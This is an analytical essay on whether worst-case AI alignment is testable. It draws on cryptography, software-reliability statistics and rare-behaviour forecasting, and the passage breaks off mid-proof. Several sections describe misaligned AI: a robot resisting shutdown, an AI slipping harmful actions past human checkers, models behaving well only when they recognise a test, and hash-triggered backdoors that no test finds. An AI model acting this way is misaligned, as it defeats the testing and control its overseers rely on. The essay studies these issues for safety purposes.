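# Cryptography and safety engineering as precedents for designing against AI failures never yet observed

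## The objection that worst-case alignment is untestable, and the reply from engineering

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It is harder than it sounds because a developer has to turn an intention into something a machine can optimize, and the translation usually leaves things out. In *AI Alignment*, a talk at Stanford University, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) described a robot whose task is to fill a cauldron. Its programmers give it a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The score leaves out other outcomes a person would care about, such as a flooded workshop, to which Yudkowsky gave an illustrative value of −10, or a death, at −1,000. Because a 99.99 percent chance of a full cauldron scores higher than a 99.9 percent chance, the robot has a reason to keep working long after a person would have stopped, and to keep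 anyone from switching it off before it finishes.

Small mismatches of this kind are familiar, and even critics of the field acknowledge them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) describes buying a plane ticket to a city and then seeing advertisements for flights there on every web page, which he attributes to badly designed evaluation functions. The dispute is about systems capable enough to evade human supervision.

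Worst-case alignment means designing AI so that it stays safe even if the trained system turns out as badly as the assumptions allow. Researchers who work this way suppose that the system has bad goals and the skill to hide them, without first estimating how likely that is, and ask which safeguards would still hold. They also assume limits on what the system can do. For example, a researcher might grant it great talent for deception but assume that it cannot alter the computer it runs on. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris describes a typical case in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). Ten clever people check an AI's proposed actions for hidden traps, while the AI, if it has bad goals, looks for a harmful action that all ten will miss. The rarity of harmful actions among all possible actions offers little protection, because the AI is searching for them.

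The habit of thought behind this comes from computer security. In his 2008 essay *The Security Mindset*, Bruce Schneier argues that engineers ordinarily think about how to make a thing work, while security people think about how someone could make it fail. He recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding no ants, only a card to send in with an address so that the company could mail some. The friend was surprised that ants came by post. Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named. In another of his examples, a student collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, then wondered who else could do the same.

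Yudkowsky added a further element in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Suppose a programmer worries that a thief might read a computer's password file. An ordinarily paranoid programmer hides the file, or encrypts it and hides the key. But if the computer can decrypt the file to check a password, a thief can also trick it into decrypting the file for him. It is better to store only a one-way hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the whole file still has nothing that the computer would accept, so the programmer no longer relies on the assumption that nobody can read it.

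The security mindset consists of asking how a system could be made to fail and removing assumptions its safety rests on, both before any attack is seen.

### The critics' case

Between 2015 and 2019, several well-known researchers dismissed warnings that advanced AI might escape human control. They were responding to broad public alarm, and the remarks quoted here do not mention worst-case alignment by name, but together they contain the objection to it.

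Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known version of this objection. In a 2015 interview in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. It might become a problem in hundreds or thousands of years, he thought, but it was so far away that "I don't know how to productively work on that." He repeated the comparison at a conference the following March and added that he did not mind other people forming committees on the question so long as he did not have to sit on one (Fortune, 2016). Ng's timeline has aged badly, but the objection does not depend on it. A researcher may see that a problem is serious and still have no way to work on it until the technology that poses it exists.

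Brooks explicitly called such work unscientific. He argued that people do not know the limits of a technology far removed from their own. Isaac Newton, handed a smartphone, could not have guessed that it needs recharging. People who argue about a remote future AI are in Newton's position, so they can credit it with any power they like. When Brooks doubted that it could do what they feared, they told him that he did not understand how powerful it would be. Brooks wrote that a claim defended in this way is "no longer falsifiable" and that the argument built on it is a matter of faith. He also criticized researchers who hope to prove mathematically that an AI shares human goals. Large teams working for years cannot prove that a program of 1,000 lines is safe from outside hackers, he argued, so they will hardly prove much about a large AI system. He added that people lived alongside horses for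 thousands of years without proving any theorems about them.

*Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), an article by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell based on his book *Human Compatible*, describes other dismissals. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, compared the worry to that of the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. He said people do not know what a new technology will do to them, and "our fearful minds fill in the details." This is close to Brooks's point but adds a psychological explanation. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker thought the warnings unnecessary because the "culture of safety in advanced societies" would take care of any serious risk. He also accused the pessimists of projecting an ambitious man's psychology onto machines, which need not share it.

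Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and then chief AI scientist at Meta, developed the objection further in 2023. In *Yann LeCun*, an interview with TIME, he asked readers to imagine someone in 1960 proposing to build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people aboard without testing it, and hope that it did not blow up. He said that nobody would do that, and that airliners became safe through decades of fine tuning and careful engineering. He argued that designing a reliable turbojet takes far more expertise than imagining hundreds of ways it could fail, and that nobody yet has a good design for superintelligent AI to work on. His general idea was that engineers might build in objectives and guardrails that the system, by construction, could not violate.

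LeCun's comparison is more serious than Ng's because it does not depend on AI being remote or harmless. He accepts that safety is a hard problem but objects to the order in which people want to tackle it. Engineers build something, watch it fail on a small scale, repair it and then build a bigger one. Worst-case alignment tries to do the work of the last step before the first has happened. But TIME's editors inserted a note at this point in the interview, saying that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error that made flying safe. LeCun accepts that mistakes with AI may hurt people, as mistakes with cars and aircraft did, but denies that they could wipe out humanity. His argument depends heavily on that denial, because engineers can learn from an accident only if it leaves someone able to learn.

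### The reply

Russell replies to Ng that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start work. Russell also thinks the Mars comparison is misleading because it suggests that nobody is pursuing the dangerous project, when companies and governments are already spending enormous sums on more capable AI. A closer parallel would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

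Russell answers Etzioni and Pinker with a comparison to nuclear engineering. He writes that calling people Luddites for warning about AI is like accusing nuclear engineers of Luddism for pointing out that a fission reaction needs controlling, and he asks whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity". A working culture of safety consists of people who point to possible failures and find ways to prevent them, so Pinker can hardly cite it as a reason for those people to keep quiet. Russell adds that neglected risks also destroy benefits. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, the world added nuclear capacity from 1991 to 2010 at about a tenth of the yearly rate it had reached just before Chernobyl.

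These replies work well against the claim that thinking about failure is premature or hostile to technology. They are weaker against Brooks, because the need for control rods in a reactor follows from known physics, and an engineer can calculate what happens without them. Russell's nuclear history is also an awkward precedent because professional safety engineers had worked on the reactors that failed.

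Russell's argument that the failures could happen rests on the machine's objectives and doesn't assume an alpha-male psychology. A machine can resist being switched off without fearing death, as long as it has a goal and can work out that it won't reach the goal once it is off. Brooks had found it absurd that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society for the sake of its task and yet fail to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell replies that the program might understand the trouble perfectly well but have no reason to act on that understanding if its designers left human concerns out of its objective.

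Russell has since taken the engineering comparison much further. In *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), he told an audience of safety researchers that the field of AI must become more like aviation and nuclear power. He thinks trying to make a finished system safe is hopeless, much as it would be with machinery from an alien spaceship. Instead, he said, developers should build systems from parts they understand, so that the systems are safe by construction and need no testing if the builders have done their job. Before releasing a system, developers should have to prove that it will not cross certain lines, such as copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers. According to NDTV, Russell was asking governments in 2026 to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

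LeCun and Russell both appeal to aviation but draw opposite lessons from it. LeCun is thinking of the decades of repair and refinement, while Russell is thinking of the regulator who wants strong evidence before an aircraft carries passengers. Both helped make flying safe, so appealing to "what engineers do" is not enough to decide between them.

Yudkowsky's version is more specific. In the 2016 talk, he named three sources of difficulty, each taken from a different field. Alignment is hard like rocketry because extreme stress breaks parts that hold up under normal use. It is like launching a space probe because a fault may appear when the machine is out of reach. And it is "sort of" like cryptography because an intelligent search may find unusual paths that the designers never considered. He told his listeners to treat the problem "like a cryptographic rocket probe". In the spoken text,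 quoted in *Why is AI alignment a hard problem?*, he qualified the cryptography comparison because an AI's code is not an intelligent adversary if everything goes right. Unlike cryptographers, who can count on having adversaries, alignment researchers are trying to avoid creating one.

The 2017 dialogue deals with this by shifting the emphasis from adversaries to search. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2400 different inputs, and 10^100 of them make it misbehave. The chance that a random input is bad is about 1 in 10^2300, so even at a billion random inputs a second, the program will almost certainly run without trouble until long after the stars have gone out. Someone who understands the program and looks for a bad input may find one in an afternoon. Yudkowsky argues that the difference comes from something selecting for the rare case, which need not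 be an enemy in any ordinary sense. A system that optimizes hard for a badly chosen goal would select for rare cases too. This is also why he doesn't trust a long run of good behaviour.

Yudkowsky then applies the lesson of the password file to AI. When told that an advanced AI was unlikely to improve itself very quickly, he answered that nobody's safety should depend on guessing the speed correctly. The developers could instead have the system measure its own improvement and, past some threshold, suspend itself until a programmer had checked the changes. For the same reason, he prefers a system that uses only methods an operator has approved to one that may use any method the operator has not forbidden. Allowing any method that isn't forbidden assumes that the operator is watching and can say no in time. This is good advice, but the proposal for AI assumes a measurement of improvement that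 the system cannot defeat, whereas the password example relies on hash functions, which already exist and have been studied closely. Yudkowsky concedes that the suspension might not work as intended, and calls that a better problem to have.

Shlegeris explains most plainly why a researcher might assume the worst without believing it. The inventors of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate privately without first sharing a secret key, asked how this could be possible if an eavesdropper read every message between them. An onlooker might object that usually nobody is listening. The cryptographers could agree and carry on. If they solve the problem under that assumption, the solution also covers every milder case. If they fail, they learn that they must find some other way of keeping eavesdroppers out. Alignment researchers do something similar when they develop a training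 method on the assumption that they will have no tools for seeing inside the model. They may well expect to have such tools, and they want a method that does not need them. (This is only one of several reasons for worst-case thinking that Shlegeris separates.)

### The argument set out in premises

The argument below combines parts from Russell, Yudkowsky and Shlegeris. It adds fault-tolerant computing to their examples. This is the design of computers that keep working when some of their parts break.

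1. Cryptographers, designers of fault-tolerant computers and nuclear engineers design against failures that they have not seen and cannot fully test.
2. What they do is sound engineering.
3. Worst-case alignment resembles their work in the respects that make it sound.

People draw two different conclusions from these premises and often do not say which one they mean. One is that worst-case alignment is legitimate research, and that critics are wrong to demand an observed failure before anyone starts. The other is that worst-case alignment can succeed in making a very capable AI safe.

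Designing for the worst case can be worthwhile without being guaranteed to succeed, as Yudkowsky's dialogue illustrates. One of his characters says that people with the security mindset sometimes fail to build secure systems, and that people without it always fail if the system is at all complex. If that is right, the mindset is worth having, though the same character says it gives only a chance of lasting longer than 24 hours. Russell's call for proofs before release sets a much higher standard, since a developer who could not produce the proof would not be allowed to release the system. Brooks's two complaints differ in the same way. The work is not legitimate if, as he complains, claims about future AI are unfalsifiable. His other complaint, that proofs about large AI systems are a vain hope, could be true of legitimate work and would mean that it might fail, at least where it relies on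 proof.

The two conclusions also require different premises. If the conclusion is that the work is legitimate, "sound" in the second premise need only mean that competent people have good reasons for working this way. The resemblance in the third premise can then be fairly loose. It is enough that failure would be very harmful, that waiting for it would be reckless, and that researchers can reason about it in a way that lets others show them wrong. If the conclusion is that the work will succeed, the second premise has to be that these methods produced results, such as ciphers that resisted attack and reactors that did not melt down. The third then has to specify what produced those results and establish that alignment has it too.

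LeCun's objection is best read as an attack on the third premise. A nuclear engineer can analyse a reactor design and a cryptographer can analyse a written algorithm, but LeCun says nobody has a workable design for a superintelligent machine. Yudkowsky's "sort of" points to another weakness. The eavesdropper in Shlegeris's example is easy to describe, because he simply reads everything the two parties send, and a cryptographer can check a proposed scheme against that description. To do the same for a misaligned AI, a researcher would have to say what it wants, what it can see and what it can do, and it is far from obvious that anyone can.

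Some of the doubt comes from within alignment research. A caution that circulated there in 2021 compares the field's task to curing a disease that has not yet appeared. Doctors could not collect data on such a disease or try drugs against it. Science is normally trusted because scientists model something, predict what it will do and check the prediction against observation. Engineers try the best available solution, see how it breaks and try again. Both methods are weaker when the technology does not exist. Researchers can experiment on toy problems or on present-day systems that seem similar, but they then need a separate argument that the similarity holds where it matters, which the experiment cannot supply. They may also get only one attempt with the real technology.

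On this view, much of what the critics say about testing is correct, but their conclusion is wrong. Science and engineering remain useful, but researchers can no longer rely on them without thinking about why they work, and should borrow other ways of producing knowledge wherever they find them. One source is theoretical computer science, where researchers often show without experiments that a problem is hard by showing that an easier version of it is hard. A similar argument exists in alignment. If it is difficult to make a machine pursue human values when those values are fixed, it should be at least as difficult when they keep changing. Whether the fixed case really is easier is open to dispute, but people can debate that without experiments too.

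The gap has narrowed since 2021 because researchers can now experiment on systems much closer to the ones that worried them. Some of it remains, because an experiment on a system that cannot outwit its testers does not establish what a system that can outwit them would do. Anyone who relies on such an experiment has to argue separately that its results apply to the more capable system.

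## What testing can and cannot show about rare failures

A critic who calls a failure untestable may mean that nobody has ever seen it happen, as nobody had seen a reactor core melt when engineers designed the first reactors. The critic may instead mean that the failure is so rare that a test would have to run for centuries to catch it. Or the critic may mean that no test of any length would reveal it, because the system fails only in circumstances that testers cannot create, or because it behaves well whenever someone is testing it.

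A failure that nobody has seen may be simple to test for, as when a carmaker crashes a new model into a wall before selling it. People easily confuse unseen failures with rare ones. Rare failures are harder to test for, though engineers can at least calculate how much harder.

### How long a test has to run

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli started from a simple model of how software fails. A program receives a stream of inputs, each with a small chance p of triggering a hidden fault. The chance that n inputs in a row trigger no fault is (1 − p)^n, which for small p and large n is very close to e^(−np). If the inputs arrive at a steady pace, this becomes e^(−λt), where t is the running time in hours and λ is the average number of failures per hour.

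The length of the test follows from that expression. If the true failure rate were λ or higher, a clean run of t hours would happen with a probability of at most e^(−λt). A tester who wants confidence C that the rate is below λ has to make that probability no greater than 1 − C. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

t = −ln(1 − C) / λ

The most often quoted requirement for critical systems on civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing with 99 percent confidence that a system meets it would take about 4.6 billion hours of testing (−ln(0.01) ≈ 4.6), or 525,000 years, without a single failure. Even 95 percent confidence would take 3 billion hours. The requirement is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that it leaves about a one in ten chance of at least one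 such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli calculated how long the first failure would take, on average, in a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. It would take more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. Fault-tolerant computers were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

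They also examined the popular shortcut of fixing each bug as it appears, plotting the falling failure rate and extending the line. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to about 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet an airliner's requirement once its programmers had removed 23 bugs. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years.

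Littlewood and Strigini explain that debugging slows down in this way because testers find the faults that cause frequent trouble early, and those that remain rarely appear. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. In tests of a military-style command and control system, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

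Their best-known result concerns a program that has never failed. They used Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. An observer who starts with no opinion about the program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing should put the chance that it lasts another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one in two, and the chance of another million is about one in a thousand. Anyone who is confident of a million hours after a test of that length must get most of that confidence from something other than the test.

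Littlewood and Strigini also examined other kinds of evidence. Even if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, a similar calculation gives about a one in twelve chance that the next product will fall short. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the program, which may not match the world. Engineers of physical structures can add a safety margin because a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. Software lacks this continuity, so a program can handle one input correctly and fail on a very similar one. There is also often nothing like load that testers can increase to create conditions much harder than ordinary use. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if engineers built a system this dependable, they would not know it until after very extensive use.

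Regulators have handled the limits of testing in different ways. The guidelines for aviation software set no number for the probability of failure, on the grounds that no available method could establish it. They prescribed good development practice instead, which Littlewood and Strigini thought insufficient. British nuclear guidelines barred designers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed to be safer than that had to have other protection as well. The British approach is more honest because it makes designers plan around the limits of what they can know about the software.

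Computers have since become far cheaper. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that engineers could now simulate enormous amounts of testing, but thought this shifted the doubt to the simulated environment and the program that decides whether each result was correct. They denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect.

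### From hours to conversations

AI developers usually count trials rather than hours, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose a model completes 10,000 trials without a harmful act. The highest failure rate compatible with this result at 95 percent confidence is the p for which (1 − p)^10,000 equals 0.05, which is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 300,000 failures. The true number may be far smaller, or even zero, but the test cannot rule out 300,000.

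To bring the limit down to one expected failure in a billion uses, the developer would need about 3 billion clean trials. This is more feasible than half a million years of flight, because a developer can copy a model at little cost and chatbots already answer billions of queries a day. However, someone or something has to judge all 3 billion outputs. This is straightforward if the feared failure is a wrong sum, but a judge may miss a deliberate weakness in a long piece of code, which would make the count of zero failures unreliable.

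In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of this kind, which are questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer. His first example was whether a yearly radiation dose of 150 millirems, close to the official limit, harms the genes of mice. Experiments at high doses suggested that this dose would raise the mutation rate by half a percent. Confirming so small an effect directly, at 95 percent confidence, would take about 8 billion mice.

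His second example was a catastrophic reactor accident. Analysts had put the probability at around one in ten million per reactor per year, and checking that figure directly would require building about 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years. Weinberg also doubted such figures because nobody could prove that the analysts had thought of every way a reactor could fail. His later essay *Science and Its Limits* applies the same calculation to real operating experience. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the world's light-water reactors ran for about 1,500 reactor-years without another core melt. That supported 78 percent confidence that the rate was below one in 1,000 per reactor-year, a much weaker claim than one in ten million.

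Weinberg thought engineers could keep working when they reached such a question. He regarded rapidly developing engineering as partly trans-scientific by nature, since nobody builds a trial copy of a huge dam and watches it for cracks for a century. Engineers who are unsure how a new alloy will behave make the parts strong enough for the worst conditions they can imagine. But Weinberg wanted people to settle everything they could scientifically before sending the remaining questions to procedures such as licensing hearings, where opponents can cross-examine the experts.

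He used the word for several different obstacles. Some questions cost too much to answer. Others are about values, or about the behaviour of a particular individual, which he thought science would never predict the way it predicts the path of a projectile. In a letter to the journal, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, a reader asked for a clearer line between questions that science inherently cannot answer and those it cannot answer yet. The mouse experiment fits neither category, because the method is known and the only obstacle is the expense. An AI system that hides its intentions presents a different problem, because spending more on the same test might not reveal them.

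### Inputs that somebody chooses

All these calculations assume that the test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability always depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another.

Yudkowsky's one-kilobyte program, from his dialogue for MIRI, is an extreme case of this. Its bad inputs are so rare that a tester who tried random inputs would never see a failure. The tester would report an extremely low failure rate, which would be correct if the inputs in real use were also random. But an attacker who understands the program can choose a bad input and make it fail on the first attempt. The formula for t still holds, but its λ was the failure rate for random inputs, and the attacker's choice of inputs raises that rate to nearly one failure per attempt.

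The natural response is for testers to search for failures too. AI companies do this through red-teaming, in which people or other models look for prompts that make a model misbehave. A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because no formula converts it into a failure rate. The searchers may have looked in the wrong place or been less clever than a future attacker. A search can also make the risk seem higher than it is, by finding failures so rare that no user would ever encounter them.

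### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

An ordinary test records only whether an answer was harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to get more information from each query by measuring how likely it was to draw a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. Even a query that a model nearly always refuses may have a small chance of drawing a harmful answer, so a thousand queries that drew none in a test can still have different elicitation probabilities.

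The method focuses on the queries that came closest to eliciting the failure. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They assume that the highest scores follow a pattern common in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest members of a sample. Under that assumption, if a fraction 1/n of all queries score above ψ, then log(1/n) = aψ + b for some constants a and b, so the top scores lie on a straight line when plotted against log(1/n). The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores from a small test, then extend it to estimate how dangerous the worst of 10,000 or 100,000 queries is likely to be.

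The researchers tested this method on several of Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. For the single worst query, 72 percent of forecasts were that close across all combinations of test size and deployment size. About a third of these forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave a model different standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 when the small test had produced no bad choice.

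A factor of ten is a wide margin of error by most standards, but a forecast with that margin is a large improvement on a test that finds no failures and leaves the developer to guess. The forecasts covered sets of queries at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues think the trend would continue to billions of queries, but generating that many to check would be too expensive. Butler and Finelli had warned about this kind of extrapolation, noting that a model that is accurate at moderate reliability may not be accurate at extreme reliability, and that no affordable experiment can settle whether it is.

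By 2026, several groups were borrowing techniques that statisticians developed for other rare events. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method in which researchers adjust a model's internal activity until harmful answers become common, sample from this unsafe version, and then correct mathematically for how much more likely they have made each answer. They could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would most likely contain no harmful answers.

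Others break one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts that make a model produce enormously long or repetitive answers. The researchers draw a batch of prompts, keep the worst (for example, the worst tenth), generate new prompts like those, and repeat. If one prompt in ten passes each of four stages, the probability of passing all four is one in 10,000, but the researchers never have to find anything rarer than one in ten. With as few as 200 trials, the method produced estimates for ten openly available models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

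The figures depend on where the prompts come from. Eshra and colleagues generate theirs artificially, by a fixed procedure, so that they can compare models under the same conditions, and they say that their probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and they do not consider attackers who adapt to the model. These methods therefore help considerably with the problem of rarity, but their results still apply to real use only if the test prompts resemble real ones.

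### When the system can recognise a test

Language models can often tell that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. A model with this ability could behave differently when it is tested, though having the ability does not mean that it does.

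If a model acts well whenever it suspects a test, 10,000 clean trials put an upper limit on its failure rate only in situations that look like tests to it. More trials of the same kind would lower that limit but would still put no limit on how often the model fails elsewhere. Statistical extrapolation does not help either, because the data it starts from describe only behaviour under test.

Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic, for example by replaying queries from actual users. A replayed conversation may contain no sign that it is a test, but it includes only the opportunities to misbehave that users happened to offer. If a model would misbehave only when it could, say, switch off its own monitoring, testers have to fake that opportunity convincingly. This becomes harder as models get better at detecting fakes, and testers may not know when their fakes have stopped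 working.

A program can be built to misbehave in a way that no feasible amount of testing would reveal. Suppose it misbehaves only when it receives an input whose one-way hash equals a stored value. A tester who knows the value still cannot work backwards to the input, so neither random trials nor a determined search will find it. The person who chose the input can trigger the misbehaviour at once. Anyone who read the code would notice the suspicious comparison, but researchers cannot yet read a large neural network as they read code. The example shows that a system can behave well on every input anyone has tried, including inputs chosen by clever searchers, and still be certain to fail on another. This holds whether or not ordinary training would produce a trigger this neat.

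### Which claims evidence can refute

Brooks complained that claims about dangerous future AI are unfalsifiable, meaning no observation could prove them wrong. A similar dispute exists in computer security. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) starts from the fact that no observation can prove a system secure, although a break-in proves it insecure. A system with no known break-ins may be secure, or it may not yet have faced an attacker able to break in.

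Some common kinds of security advice cannot be refuted by any observation. For example, to refute the claim that a password must be long to be safe, someone would have to produce a short password that is safe, but nobody can observe that a password will never be guessed. Herley mentions that he had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but this doesn't show that the password was safe. Because evidence can add precautions but never remove them, they accumulate. Someone who followed the usual advice and memorised a different random password for each of 100 accounts would have to remember as much as the first 1,362 digits of pi.

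Herley's argument applies to claims that a precaution is necessary, not to security as a whole. A claim that a precaution is sufficient can be refuted by one successful attack. He makes a related distinction about the assumptions behind security proofs. If cryptographers wrongly assume that an attacker cannot solve a certain mathematical problem, a successful attack can expose the mistake, but if they assume that an attacker will steal the password file and nobody ever would, nothing will reveal that they were too pessimistic.

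Worst-case alignment contains claims of both kinds. "Advanced AI will escape human control unless developers adopt this method" is an undated claim that a precaution is necessary, so Brooks is right that no observation could refute it. Experience also cannot correct the pessimistic assumption that a trained system has bad goals and hides them well. A laboratory that accepts every precaution defended in this way has no means of ranking them or dropping any.

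But a researcher can also claim that a particular safeguard will stop a system with stated goals and abilities. In Shlegeris's example, ten people check an AI's proposed actions for hidden traps. Anyone who thinks ten are enough can hire clever people, or train a model, to devise traps and see whether any get past the checkers. If even one does, the claim is false, and the experiment does not require a dangerous AI to exist. Herley recommends much the same fix for security advice, which is to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference, so that people can check whether it does. Lifeboats, for example, should be judged by whether they help passengers when a ship is sinking, since they make no difference before then.

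Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, found little clarity about what "scientific" means in security research. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) is more hopeful and argues that security claims should develop as scientific theories do, with each counterexample leading to a better version. That seems a reasonable standard for alignment too, as long as the counterexamples are found in a laboratory, because the first one in a system already running power grids might cause serious harm.

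### The sense the objection needs

The objection that worst-case alignment is "untestable" singles out alignment only if it means that no test could reveal the failure at all. If it means only that nobody has seen the failure, it also counts against every engineer who has fixed a design on paper. If it means that a full test would take too long, it counts against civil aviation too, because regulators there require a failure rate that nobody can measure in advance. Few critics of worst-case alignment would accept either result, and LeCun certainly could not, since he holds up airliners as the model of how to make things safe.

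The objection has some merit in that form. No examination of outward behaviour would expose a capable system that recognises tests and behaves well in them. Flight computers and reactors offer no precedent for this, because they do not act differently when an inspector is present. Defending worst-case alignment by pointing to the billion-hour requirement therefore answers a weaker objection and leaves this one unaddressed.

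In its strong form, however, the objection also counts against the critics' own proposal, which is that developers should build AI systems, watch how they fail and repair them, as engineers did with jets. If the worst failures don't appear while people are watching, trial and error will miss them too, and a developer who waits to see them before taking precautions will wait until the system is in use.

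## What a proof of security establishes, and how proven schemes have failed

Cryptographers often cannot learn from failures either, because whoever breaks a cipher usually gains most by keeping quiet about it. Since the late 1990s they have relied heavily on proofs, which can rule out attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

Cryptographers call this provable security, and the name promises more than the proofs deliver. A typical proof does not establish that a scheme is unbreakable. It establishes that anyone who broke the scheme in a stated way, with stated means, could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. Such a proof has four parts, according to Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, a survey of their own fifteen years of criticism of the field:

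1. A precise description of the protocol, including every check that the honest parties make on what they receive.
2. A definition of the adversary, covering its goal, the ways it can interact with the protocol and its computing power.
3. The assumptions, for example that nobody can factor very large numbers in a reasonable time.
4. The proof itself, which shows that if the adversary reaches its goal, one of the assumptions must be false.

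Koblitz and Menezes add that someone should then tell users exactly what the theorem guarantees. They would prefer to call these proofs "arguments", because people outside the specialty feel entitled to question an argument but tend to accept a proof without reading it.

### What counts as breaking a cipher

The second part requires a decision about what the attacker is trying to do. *Symmetric Encryption*, a textbook chapter by Bellare and Rogaway, shows why the obvious answers fail. An attacker who recovers the secret key has broken a cipher, but so has one who reads the messages without finding the key. Keeping the attacker from reading whole messages is not enough either. Suppose an investor sends a broker one bit for each stock on a list, with 1 meaning "buy". An attacker who learns only the first bit knows whether the investor wants the first stock, and one who learns only the sum of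 the bits knows how many stocks the investor is buying. The possible leaks are endless, so a definition of security cannot list them all.

Cryptographers replace the list with a game. A referee picks a secret key at random and tosses a coin once. The attacker submits two messages of the same length, labelled left and right. The referee encrypts the left message if the coin came up heads and the right one if tails, and hands over the result. The attacker can then submit more pairs, choosing each in light of the earlier answers, for as long as its resources last. Every answer comes from the same side, because the referee keeps using the original toss. At the end the attacker guesses which side it was.

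If the attacker guesses correctly with probability p, its advantage is

advantage = 2p − 1

An attacker's advantage is 0 if it guesses at random, and so is right half the time, and 1 if it is always right. A scheme is secure in this sense if no attacker with a practical amount of computing time and data can get an advantage noticeably above 0. If the scheme leaked anything about the investor's message, an attacker could win by submitting two messages that differ in what is leaked.

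Real eavesdroppers can seldom choose what their victims write. Cryptographers still assume the attacker has this power, because they want encryption to protect any message in any format, so that users don't have to think about which formats are safe.

Bellare and Rogaway test the definition on electronic codebook mode, a scheme known to be bad. It is the simplest way to encrypt a long message with a block cipher, which uses a key to turn each n-bit block into another n-bit block and never gives two different blocks the same result. The message is cut into blocks, and each one is encrypted separately. The attacker submits a left message made of two different blocks and a right message made of the same block twice. The two encrypted blocks match if the referee is encrypting the right message and differ if not, so the attacker wins every time after a single question.

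This attack works however good the block cipher is. The weakness would matter in practice to a missile base whose only messages are "fire" and "don't fire". An eavesdropper who saw one encrypted message and then saw a missile take off would understand every later message.

### From an attack on the scheme to an attack on the cipher

Counter mode is a better way to use the same cipher. The sender encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to produce a stream of random-looking blocks, then combines each one with a block of the message using XOR. XOR compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, so applying it twice with the same stream restores the message. The sender never uses a number twice under one key.

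The proof that counter mode is secure assumes that nobody without the key can tell the block cipher from a random permutation, which is a one-to-one pairing of inputs with outputs, chosen at random from all such pairings. The proof is a reduction, a method for converting any successful attack on counter mode into a successful attack on the cipher.

1. Suppose that some program A wins the left-or-right game against counter mode with advantage ε, after seeing s encrypted blocks in total.
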